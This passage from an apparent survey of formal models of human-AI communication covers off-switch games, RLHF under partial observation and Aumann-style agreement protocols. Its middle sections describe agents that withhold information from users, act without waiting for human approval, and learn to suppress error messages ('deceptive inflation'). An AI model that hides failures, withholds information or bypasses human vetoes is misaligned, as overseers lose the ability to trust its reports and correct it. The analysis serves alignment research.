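The two full-page cases average 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by the length of the manual page, which makes it easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. The summary does better because the user makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake, and the summary keeps her from knowing how much is at stake. For a much less reliable user, with β = 0.1, the full page is better (2.60 to 2.39), because she needs to know when to take care. A perfectly rational user gets 4 either way. So human error can give an agent a reason to withhold information,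 but more error doesn't always make that reason stronger.

### The experiment with five products

To see how these reasons trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first quality of each product, and the agent sees the second quality of only some products. Before she chooses, the agent hides a fixed number of products, starting with those whose second quality it expects to be lowest. She then chooses noisily among the rest, based on the quality she sees.

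Suppose the agent knows the second quality of two products. The average payoffs for the most and least reliable humans can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | She picks at random | She always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human picks at random, the agent should hide four products and so make the choice itself, even though it knows less about them than she does, but it should hide only one if she chooses well. In simulations with 30,000 trials for each setting, the best number to hide also fell as she became more reliable, and it rose as the agent learned about more of the products. An agent with no private knowledge only did harm by hiding products.

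The human in this game never asks why a product is missing, and the agent can't directly tell her what it knows. Both restrictions favour interference. Emmons and colleagues had no human subjects and tested only this game, so their numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how often real assistants face it.

### When an agent should not wait for the human

In the original off-switch game, a rational human knows the value of the agent's proposed action, so the agent never loses by waiting for her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same choices but gives the agent and the human each only part of the relevant evidence.

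In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has some code for the job, and only the agent knows whether the code is of a legacy type written for 1.0 or a modern type written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0. If it runs, both receive:

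| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the human switches the agent off. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it proceed. The average payoff is 1.

The human and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the human follows the same rule as before. Their average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest they can reach. The agent accepts a loss of 1 on version 2.0, where the legacy code fails without doing damage, to gain 3 on version 1.0, where the human would have stopped it.

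Neither side makes a mistake in this game, and together they know everything they need, but the agent can't tell the human which code it has. If it could, she could make the right decision every time, and always waiting would earn 2. Instead, she has to learn about the code from whether the agent waits. When it waits under the better plan, she can infer that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is optimal if the agent's evidence adds nothing to the human's, even when she doesn't know the whole state. If her evidence adds nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to wait. They also found counterexamples showing that, between these two cases, an agent doesn't always wait more often as the human learns more or as the agent learns less.

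In a variant where the human can learn more, there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. The payoffs from running type A on the three versions are 1, −2 and 3, and those from running type B are −5, 3 and 3. If she sees only the first digit of her version, the best plan is for the agent always to wait and for her to approve only on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she can approve on 1.1 as well. The average payoff is then 7/6 if the agent always waits, but 4/3 if it runs type A without asking. With her better information, the code can run in every case except type B on version 1.0, but only if the agent stops consulting her about type A.

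The other counterexample involves an agent that fixes bugs for a programmer. She is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. In those three cases, an attempted fix earns 2, 3 and 4 for a novice and −4, −1 and 2 for an expert. An agent that can count the bugs waits unless there are many, which gives her the chance to stop the attempt, and the pair averages 11/6. If the agent can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few, and the average falls to 5/3. If it also waited in the other two cases, an expert could stop the attempt that loses 1, but she doesn't know the number of bugs, so she would also stop the one that earns 2.

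Removing noise from what the two players see never lowers the best payoff they can reach together. Garber and colleagues explain that it changes which combinations of cases the pair can act on, and the best combination may need either more waiting or less.

An agent that can tell the human everything it has seen loses nothing by always waiting, and a human who can tell the agent everything can safely leave every decision to it. When communication is more limited, reducing the number of messages the human can send can make the agent wait less. In one example, it waits 40% of the time if she can send one of two messages, and 20% if she can send none. Without her message, the agent can't tell when the action would be safe, so it switches itself off instead of waiting. It doesn't act without consulting her any more often, which makes the result less worrying.

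Garber and colleagues also claim that giving the agent a larger vocabulary can make it wait less. In their printed example, the plan they call optimal only ties with a plan in which the agent always waits, at 9.75 each. Slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie in favour of less waiting, so the claim holds even though the printed numbers don't establish it.

These plans rely on the human drawing conclusions from the agent's decision to wait. Many people wouldn't, so Garber and colleagues also studied a human who looks only at her own evidence. Changes in what either side knows had the same odd effects on waiting, but now giving the human more information could also lower the pair's payoff. In their example, the pair earns ½ on average if she can recognise only the worst of three situations, but only ⅓ if she can tell all three apart. With the extra information, she vetoes the action in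 a situation where it looks bad on average, although the agent would have consulted her there only when the action was good. This human error gives the agent the kind of motive that Emmons and colleagues describe for keeping her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't always wait for the human can be a concern even when its plan has the highest payoff for her. The payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, and then the agent's independence could do more harm than the calculation shows. The model also assumes that consulting her carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. They don't claim that situations like their examples are common, but the examples show that a designer can't make an agent more willing to accept shutdown simply by giving the human more information or the agent less.

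### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In both of these models, the agent receives the human's true payoff. In RLHF, by contrast, a model learns from people's judgements of its work, and people may judge well only what they can see. Earlier mathematical analyses of RLHF had assumed that evaluators see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an evaluator sees only part of each trajectory, the sequence of states in an attempt.

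Their model has four steps:

1. The agent produces a trajectory s, and the evaluator sees only a record of it, O(s), such as a log.
2. She forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced that record.
3. She works out the average return, or total reward, of those trajectories, weighted by her belief. When she compares two attempts, she usually prefers the one with the higher average.
4. The training method assumes that she saw the trajectories themselves, so it credits each trajectory with the value she gave its record.

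With G for the true return and B for her belief, the return that training learns is:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

The human's guess about what she didn't see thus becomes part of the reward. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to install graphics drivers, which adds 1 to the reward, and may then try to install CUDA. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, adding 10 if it succeeds and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

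If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA does not, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers or hidden a failed CUDA installation. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, she values such a log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2.

| What happened | True return | Return learned from her feedback |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
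| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

An agent that tries to install CUDA openly earns (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the human's feedback gives it the same score. If it suppresses errors, it earns only (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but her feedback gives it (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, and with these payoffs it does so whenever she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6. If she puts that chance at 90%, she values a silent log at −4.4, below the −4 she gives a visible failure, and the agent scores higher by leaving its errors visible.

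Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with a truly optimal policy, it looks better to the evaluator and makes her overestimate its returns by more on average. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to ½ × 3 = 1.5. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a failure was hidden. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but she values its log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA earns 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly. Training therefore favours the open attempt, which will probably fail, because it leaves a clear record. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy reduces the evaluator's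 underestimates but earns less true reward than the optimal policy.

They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, these are the only ways for such training to go wrong. If feedback with unlimited data favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over the ones that are, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same argument applies to direct preference optimisation, a related method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

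These failures require a mistake as well as missing information. If the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her judgements would be right on average, however little she saw. In the example, she would know that an agent that always tries to install CUDA never stops after the drivers. She would then read the silent log as a certain failure worth −5, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. Instead, her belief stays at 50% while training changes the agent. The training method also wrongly treats a judgement about a log as a judgement about what happened.

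Lang and colleagues tested a corrected version of the method. They gave it the exact belief of a simulated evaluator and had it look for returns that would explain her choices. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four versions of their examples, and the corrected method found it in three. It failed in the example with the 50% belief because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The method can infer only the average value of these two outcomes from her choices, so it can assign far too high a value to success with suppressed errors. One of the three successes had the same gap in its evidence, and Lang and colleagues attribute that result to luck.

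Unlike the harmless ambiguities described earlier, this one can change which policy looks best. Where no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed belief provably causes only a small error in the learned return. But designers would find it hard to write down an evaluator's beliefs, because beliefs differ from person to person and, in a complicated task, an evaluator may form no belief about most of what happened.

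The tests used tiny problems and no real people, but Emmons and colleagues cite two experimental studies from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. As an alternative to modelling the evaluator's beliefs, Lang and colleagues point to a proposal by Mallen and Belrose (2024) to combine many cheap judgements based on partial evidence with fewer, more expensive ones based on all of it. An evaluator could also question the agent about what she can't see, but this would help only if the agent's answers were true, and Lang and colleagues describe the problem of drawing out what a model knows as unsolved.

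## How exchanging estimates leads to agreement from a shared prior

A person who can't see what an agent has seen can still ask it for an estimate, such as the probability that she would accept a certain plan. She can then reply with her own estimate, and the agent may revise its first one. If both started with the same prior and reason perfectly, this exchange brings their estimates together without either describing any evidence. Nayebi's framework builds on the game theory theorems behind this result.

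### Knowledge partitions and common knowledge

Suppose a person and a robot are preparing a dinner for the person's sister, who has invited between one and nine guests, with each number equally likely. The sister has told the robot how many taxis the guests need, with three guests to a taxi. She has told the person how many tables to set out, with four guests to a table.

A knowledge partition divides the possible states into groups that a party can't tell apart. Here the states are the possible numbers of guests:

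- The robot's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}.
- The person's partition is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}.

If one guest is coming, the robot knows only that the number is from 1 to 3, and the person knows only that it is from 1 to 4.

A fact is common knowledge if both parties know it, both know that the other knows it, both know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In the example, both know that at most six guests are coming, and each knows that the other knows it. But this isn't common knowledge, because she doesn't know that the robot knows that she knows it. As far as she can tell, there may be four guests, in which case the robot would have heard about two taxis. It would then think that there might be five guests, and that she might have heard about two tables and be expecting as many as eight.

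One can find what is common knowledge by merging overlapping groups from the two partitions until no overlaps remain. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the merged group that contains the true state. Here {1, 2, 3} overlaps {1, 2, 3, 4}, which overlaps {4, 5, 6}, and the chain continues up to 9. So at the start, the parties have common knowledge only that there will be one to nine guests.

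### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. This holds even if they have quite different information. The proof is short:

1. Let E be the merged group that contains the true state. It consists of whole groups from the robot's partition.
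2. The robot's estimate, p, is common knowledge, so the robot would give the same estimate in every one of those groups.
3. The probability of the event given E is the average of the robot's estimates in these groups, weighted by how likely each group is. An average of equal numbers is that number, so the probability given E is p.
4. E also consists of whole groups from the person's partition. By the same argument, the probability given E equals her estimate, q. Therefore p = q.

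A robot and a person can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states. The robot can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The person can recognise 4 but can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. They are estimating the probability that the state is 1 or 4, and the true state is 1. The robot's estimate is ½, as it would be in any state, so the person knows it. Her estimate is ⅓, and the robot knows this because it has ruled out state 4.

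Saying the estimates aloud ends the disagreement, although neither announcement is a surprise. When she says ⅓, it becomes common knowledge that the state isn't 4. If the state were 3, the robot would now say 0. It says ½ instead, so she can rule out 3, and her estimate rises to ½.

### Four announcements

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two parties with a shared prior who take turns announcing their current estimates always reach agreement if the number of states is finite. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they restate the rule that a listener learns from an announcement by discarding every state in which the speaker would have announced something else.

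Now suppose the robot plans to bake a pie for three or four people. The human would accept this plan if she knew that three or four guests were coming, and would otherwise reject it. The event "the human would accept this plan" is therefore {3, 4}. In fact, one guest is coming, and the robot speaks first.

| Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | Ruled out | Still possible, as common knowledge |
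|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: ⅓ | 0 if there were three taxis | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Person: ½ | 0 if there were two tables | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Robot: ⅓ | 1 if there were two taxis | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Person: ⅓ | Nothing different | None | 1 to 3 |

The robot's second announcement repeats its first but still gives her new information. If four guests were coming, the robot would have heard about two taxis, and it would have inferred from her reply of ½ that the number was exactly four. It would then have said 1. Because it said ⅓ again, she can rule out four guests, and her estimate falls from ½ to ⅓.

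They agree on ⅓, although she would reject the pie. That is the best estimate their evidence allows, since together they know only that there are one to three guests. In other cases, parties can reach agreement without revealing everything they know.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that a correct exchange can begin with any finite series of estimates, provided that no announcement of 0 or 1 is followed by disagreement. In one of their examples, both parties say ¼ twice and then both say ¾. The parties may therefore still have more to learn from each other after their estimates match, and a long disagreement doesn't prove that one of them is irrational.

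### How many messages agreement takes

Agreement is of little use to the person and the agent if it takes too long to reach. Two parties reach ε-δ agreement when their estimates differ by at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that if they share a prior and take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to do this.

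| Largest difference (ε) | Chance of a larger one (δ) | Messages needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

Halving δ doubles the limit, while halving ε quadruples it. The limits don't depend on the number of states, so they are the same for nine possible numbers of guests as for every possible arrangement of the files on a computer. They are upper limits, and the estimates in the dinner example match after only three messages.

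The limit exists because a disagreement always teaches the next speaker something. Aaronson measured this progress by the average square of the latest estimate, taken over all the states that were possible at the start. In the dinner example:

- The robot's first estimate is ⅓ if there are one to six guests and 0 if there are more. The average square is 6/9 × 1/9 = 2/27.
- The person's reply is ½ for one to four guests and 0 for more, which gives 4/9 × 1/4 = 3/27.
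- The robot's next estimate is ⅓ for one to three guests, 1 for four and 0 for more, which gives 3/9 × 1/9 + 1/9 × 1 = 4/27.
- Her next estimate is the same as the robot's in every state, so the figure stays at 4/27.

The average estimate stays at 2/9, but as the parties learn more, their estimates move away from this average towards 0 and 1, which raises the average of their squares. Aaronson proved that each rise equals the average squared difference between the estimate the listener hears and the one she then forms. If these differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the rise is more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, and fewer than 1/(δε²) rises of this size can occur.

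The same argument limits the probability of a long disagreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational parties can repeat different estimates for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. But if each new estimate differs from the last by more than ½ for 400 consecutive messages, the parties must have given this situation a prior probability of at most 1/(400 × ¼), or 1%.

An exact estimate may have endless decimal places, so Aaronson also gave a version with three possible messages, each of which takes only two bits. Both parties imagine an observer, Charlie, who has the same prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. They can work out Charlie's estimate because they know everything he knows. The speaker says "high" if its estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

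For the dinner, let ε be 0.2, so that the margin is 0.05. Charlie starts at 2/9, or about 0.22:

1. The robot's estimate is ⅓, so it says "high". With three taxis it would have said "low", so Charlie rules out seven to nine guests and moves to ⅓.
2. The person's estimate is ½, so she says "high". With two tables she would have said "low", so Charlie rules out five and six and moves to ½.
3. The robot says "low". If there were four guests it would have said "high", so Charlie rules out four and moves to ⅓.
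4. The person also has an estimate of ⅓ and says "medium".

The three words carry as much information here as the exact fractions did. In general they may carry less, but the number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²). If the parties' estimates are more than ε apart, at least one party's estimate is more than ε/2 from Charlie's. When that party speaks, its message moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4, unless an earlier message has already moved someone's estimate and closed much of the gap. Aaronson's proof gives an upper limit of 3,072/(δε²) messages, though he didn't try to make the constant small.

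Announcing estimates isn't always the fastest method. Aaronson constructed cases with δ = ½ in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages, whereas a protocol that adds noise to the messages needs only two.

Aaronson's result shows that messages as simple as the ratings and safety flags in Nayebi's framework can be enough for agreement. But "high" in the three-message protocol means higher than Charlie would expect given everything both parties have said so far. A person who gives an answer four stars out of five usually isn't making that comparison, so her rating may not carry the information the proof assumes.

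The limit can be independent of the number of states because the parties have to agree only with each other. To calculate a typical function of all their evidence, even roughly, they would need to exchange more bits the more evidence they had. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* that agreement alone doesn't ensure a good decision.

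### What a person and a model would need

Aaronson's result requires a common prior, known partitions, honest messages and correct updating. A person and a trained model are unlikely to meet all four conditions.

The common prior is especially hard to defend. Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always had the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson adds that whatever made two people's priors differ, they had the same prior before it happened, so their disagreement comes from different experiences. He admits that this reasoning leads back to conception and perhaps to differences in DNA. It is even less convincing for a person and a model, since one has learned from a life and the other from a training process, and there was no earlier time at which they held the same beliefs. Nayebi calls the common prior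 a very strong assumption for humans and AI and thinks it unlikely even between two humans, so his framework does not require it.

Aaronson calculates the probability of agreement from the shared prior, not from how often situations actually occur, so the guarantee may not cover situations the parties consider unlikely. With δ at 0.01, a person and an agent could still always disagree in an emergency to which both gave a prior probability of 0.5%. If such emergencies are more common than they assumed, they may disagree more often than the guarantee suggests.

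Each party must also know the other's partition, or it can't tell what an announcement rules out. Suppose the person wrongly thinks each taxi holds four guests. She then expects the robot to say ½ for one taxi and 0 for two or three. When it says ⅓, she can't interpret the answer.

Aumann and Aaronson both reply that a full description of a state includes what each party has learned, so uncertainty about the other's evidence is part of the uncertainty about the state. This is logically sound, but it makes the calculation much harder. In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. One of them will put the chance of heads on the next toss at ⅔ whether she has seen one head in one toss or three heads in four. If the other person has seen one head in four tosses, their combined evidence gives an estimate of 3/7 in the first case and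 ½ in the second. He therefore needs a prior for how many tosses she has seen as well as for the coin.

*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could hardly carry out these inferences in practice. A single error about what the other party knows or has inferred can make every later inference wrong. Telling each other what they have seen would be easier. A coding agent can often do this by showing the user its log, but neither the agent nor the user can list everything else that shaped their estimates, such as the user's years of experience or the vast amount of text the agent was trained on.

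The assumption of honesty may fail, though it seems more plausible at first because parties with a common payoff have no reason to mislead each other. A model trained on feedback from people who see only part of its work, the case Lang and colleagues analysed, might report the probability that earns approval rather than the one its evidence supports. A person may also report an estimate she doesn't hold, for example to be polite.

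The last condition, correct updating, requires a lot of computation. If the relevant facts take 10,000 bits to describe, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each party has to track the probability of each one. Aaronson considered this obviously too much to ask and looked for ways to approximate it. People also make systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant evidence. Aumann pointed out that two people who respect each other may disagree because each suspects the other of such errors.

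Correct updating can also require people to change their minds much more than they usually do. In Aaronson's example, Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. According to Aaronson, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Strictly speaking, that is the right expectation for an outsider who hears only the announcements, but Alice also has private information and may expect something different. In the dinner example, the person's reply to the robot's first ⅓ is ½ in four of the six remaining states and 0 in the other two, which averages ⅓. But the robot has heard about one taxi, so it already knows that she will say ½. The proof of the limit needs only the outsider's average, so it still holds. Either way, Bob must treat Alice's number as strong evidence, whereas Aaronson observes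 that real people who argue often become more convinced of what they already thought.

If the speaker announces a probability of 0 or 1, a rational listener must agree at once. A user would be unwise to agree with a chatbot this readily, since it can sound certain and be wrong.

### Calibration in place of full rationality

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) names two questions that Aaronson's work leaves open: when parties can reach agreement with a practical amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel and colleagues address both by requiring less of the parties. Their example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

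Each day, the model makes a prediction about a new case, the doctor replies with hers, and they continue until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome. Collina and colleagues replace the common prior assumption with conversation calibration, which means that each party's predictions must match the outcomes on average, given the other's last prediction.

For example, suppose that on 100 days the doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery and the model replies with 70%, at the same point in each day's conversation. The model is conversation-calibrated for this pair of predictions if 70 of the 100 patients recover, even if its prediction is wrong for particular patients.

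Under this condition, disagreement makes predictions more accurate. Suppose the outcome is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and there are recoveries on 70 of 100 days. Predicting 0.5 every day gives a total squared error of 25. Predicting 0.7 reduces it to 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21. This reduction of 4 is 100 times the squared difference between the two predictions. A calibrated reply that differs from the last prediction therefore reduces the total error, which can't fall below zero. Collina and colleagues proved that if both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over enough days they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, and the final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

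Conversation calibration is much easier to achieve than full rationality. A perfect Bayesian with the right prior is calibrated given the entire conversation so far. If predictions are rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible predictions per round and about 26 billion possible conversations of ten rounds, far too many to check against experience. Conversation calibration only requires calibration given the latest two predictions, which have 121 combinations. Bayesians with a shared, correct prior always meet this weaker condition, so Aaronson's result follows as a special case.

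Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation-calibrated with any partner. The method can't make the doctor conversation-calibrated. If patients recover only 80% of the time when she says 90% in reply to the model's 80%, she doesn't meet the condition, and the guarantee no longer applies. This condition is more realistic than perfect rationality, but experiments would need to test whether people meet it.

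In another version, the parties name actions instead of probabilities, such as the treatment each thinks is best. They count as agreeing when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. Reaching agreement takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, so when ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The limit also doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes, whereas exchanging a probability for each of ten outcomes could take 10,000 rounds.

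Naming actions is easier for a person than giving numbers, but it assumes a solution to much of the alignment problem. Both parties evaluate actions with the person's utility function, so the model must already know how much she values each result, which is hidden in an assistance game. The definition of agreement also leaves the coffee game's coordination problem unsolved. If the person names the plan in which she grinds the beans and the robot names the plan in which it grinds them, they count as agreeing in the first round because the two plans are equally good.

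Finally, the protocols rely on both parties learning the true outcome after each conversation. This is reasonable when the outcome is easy to observe, such as whether a patient recovers or a person accepts a robot's pie, but less so when an agent's work is partly hidden. If a failed software installation leaves no trace, the user and the agent may both record it as a success. Their predictions can then be perfectly calibrated to the record but wrong about whether the software works.

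## Agreement when the human and the agent start from different priors

Aumann's and Aaronson's results and CIRL all require a shared prior. Nayebi drops this requirement and claims that rational parties can still reach agreement by exchanging estimates, however different their priors are. His criterion, ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, is easiest to understand for one human, one agent and one objective.

### The criterion and prior distance

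Suppose a person and a robot are considering a cake recipe that neither has tried. In state 1 the recipe is good, and in state 2 it is bad. The objective is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so each party's expected value is simply the probability it gives to a good recipe. Hers is 0.9 and the robot's is 0.1. They agree if:

Pr( |E_H[f | Π_H] − E_A[f | Π_A]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | For the recipe |
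|---|---|---|
| f | The objective, a number from 0 to 1 for each state | 1 if good, 0 if bad |
| Π_H, Π_A | What the human and the agent can tell apart when they stop talking | Neither can tell the states apart |
| E_H, E_A | Their expected values, each based on that party's own prior | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| ε | The largest difference that counts as agreement | Say 0.1 |
| δ | The limit on the chance of a larger difference | Say 0.1 |

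The difference is 0.8 in both states, so these two don't agree for any ε below 0.8, whichever party's probabilities one uses for Pr. In other cases the choice can matter, because parties with different priors also differ about how likely they are to disagree.

M is the number of objectives and N the number of parties. Each objective has its own states, priors and tolerances, and every pair of parties must meet the condition for every objective. Three people and two agents form ten pairs, so with four objectives there are 40 comparisons.

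Nayebi measures how far apart two parties start by their prior distance:

ν = the smallest possible value of ‖P_H − p‖₁ + ‖P_A − p‖₁

P_H and P_A are the human's and the agent's priors, p is any prior they might share, and ‖P_H − p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between P_H and p over all states. If p gives each state of the recipe a probability of ½, each party differs from it by 0.4 in both states, which adds up to 0.8 per party and 1.6 in total. If p is the human's prior, the total is still 1.6, all of it from the agent. Every p between the two priors gives the same total, so ν equals ‖P_H − P_A‖₁, which can range from 0 to 2.

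### The algorithm

Nayebi's algorithm deals with one objective at a time:

1. Each party announces its expected value.
2. Each listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have said something else. This refines the listener's partition, which means that it splits some of the groups of states the listener couldn't tell apart.
3. The parties test whether a single prior could explain all of their posteriors. If not, they return to step 1.
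4. If one could, they adopt it.
5. They continue with Aaronson's protocol for parties with a shared prior until their estimates are close enough.

Nayebi presented the algorithm in the same order in a talk in June 2026.

The steps can work well for parties with different priors. Suppose the person is at the shop again and the robot is in the kitchen, but this time they can phone each other. She can see whether the shop has milk, and the robot can see whether the fridge does. They want to make custard, which is worth 1 if there is milk in either place and 0 otherwise.

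| | Milk in the fridge | No milk in the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Milk in the shop | State 1 | State 2 |
| No milk in the shop | State 3 | State 4 |

Before setting out, she thought there was a 90% chance that the shop had milk. She put the chance of milk in the fridge at ¾ if the shop had some and ⅔ if it had none. The robot initially gave all four states equal probability, so whatever it finds in the fridge, it puts the chance that the shop has milk at ½. Their prior distance is 0.85.

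Before they talk, no single prior can explain these posteriors. It would have to meet four conditions:

- State 1 is three times as likely as state 2, because she says ¾ when the shop has milk.
- State 2 is as likely as state 4, because the robot gives even odds when the fridge has none.
- State 4 is half as likely as state 3, because she says ⅔ when the shop has none.
- State 3 is as likely as state 1, because the robot also gives even odds when the fridge has milk.

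Together, these would make state 1 more likely than itself by a factor of 3 × 1 × ½ × 1 = 1.5, which is impossible. If she had said ¾ in both cases, the factor would have been 1, and a prior of 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 1/8 would have explained everything.

In fact, only the fridge has milk. She phones and says ⅔. If the shop had milk, she would have said 1, so the robot learns that the shop has none and now knows the exact state. The robot says 1, so she learns that the fridge has milk. They agree that they can make custard.

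The test in step 3 now succeeds as well. Whatever the true state had been, the robot would have learned it from her announcement. Any prior that gives every state a nonzero probability can explain a party's certainty about the true state, so her own prior explains both parties' posteriors.

### What Hellman and Samet established

The test comes from the game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet (2011), who call a set of posteriors consistent if all of them follow from one probability distribution, the common prior, when each party conditions on what it knows. The common prior need not be either party's starting prior, and in the custard example it differs from the robot's.

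Whether posteriors can fail the test depends on which states each party can tell apart. We can show this with a graph that has a point for each group in the human's partition and each group in the agent's, and a line for each state, joining the two groups that contain it. In the custard example, the four points and four lines form a loop. The factors around any loop must multiply to 1, but hers did not.

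If the drawing is connected and has no loops, the partitions are what Hellman and Samet call tight, and a common prior exists whatever the posteriors are. If there are loops, the posteriors are rarely consistent with a common prior, and even when they are, a tiny change in one of them can make them inconsistent, as the change from ¾ to ⅔ did in the custard example.

A connected drawing without loops has one more point than it has lines. For their partitions to be tight, two parties therefore need one more group in total than there are states. The recipe has two states, so they would need three groups, but they have only two, one each.

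A common prior also limits the bets that parties will make. Parties lack a common prior exactly when there is some bet for which it is common knowledge that every party expects to gain. Morris proved this in 1994 for finite sets of states, and Feinberg later proved it more generally, as Hellman (2011) recounts. In the recipe example, the robot could promise to pay the person 1 if the recipe is good, and she could promise to pay the robot 1 if it is bad. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although whatever one wins the other loses.

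Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* extends this result to parties who are close to having a common prior. It introduces prior distance, which in his version runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the parties' posteriors are from consistency. If the distance is 0.01 and no one can win or lose more than 100, they can't have common knowledge that each expects to gain 1. If the distance is below a billionth, billions of dollars might have to be at stake before each party could expect to gain more than a few pennies.

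Hellman's distance shrinks as the parties learn more. It is 0 at the end of the phone call, whereas the gap between the two original priors is still 0.85. *Almost Common Priors* also proves that after enough refinements the parties must have a common prior, and uses the partitions alone to derive a limit on the number of refinements needed. Nayebi extends this theorem to many objectives and uses it to get from different priors to a shared one. But the theorem concerns what happens once the partitions have been refined, and doesn't show that announcing estimates will refine them.

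### The claimed upper bound

Nayebi claims that N rational parties will agree on all M objectives, with a total chance of failure of at most δ, after this many messages:

T = O( MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²) )

D is the largest number of states for any objective, and ε is the smallest tolerance. The O means the true limit is the expression times a constant, which the theorem doesn't specify.

The first term counts the messages needed to reach a common prior. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, because by then every state is in its own group. N parties therefore have fewer than ND splits in total for each objective. Nayebi argues that as long as the parties disagree, some partition splits within a number of messages proportional to N, even in the slowest arrangement, a ring in which messages pass from neighbour to neighbour. The number of messages per objective is therefore at most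 proportional to N²D.

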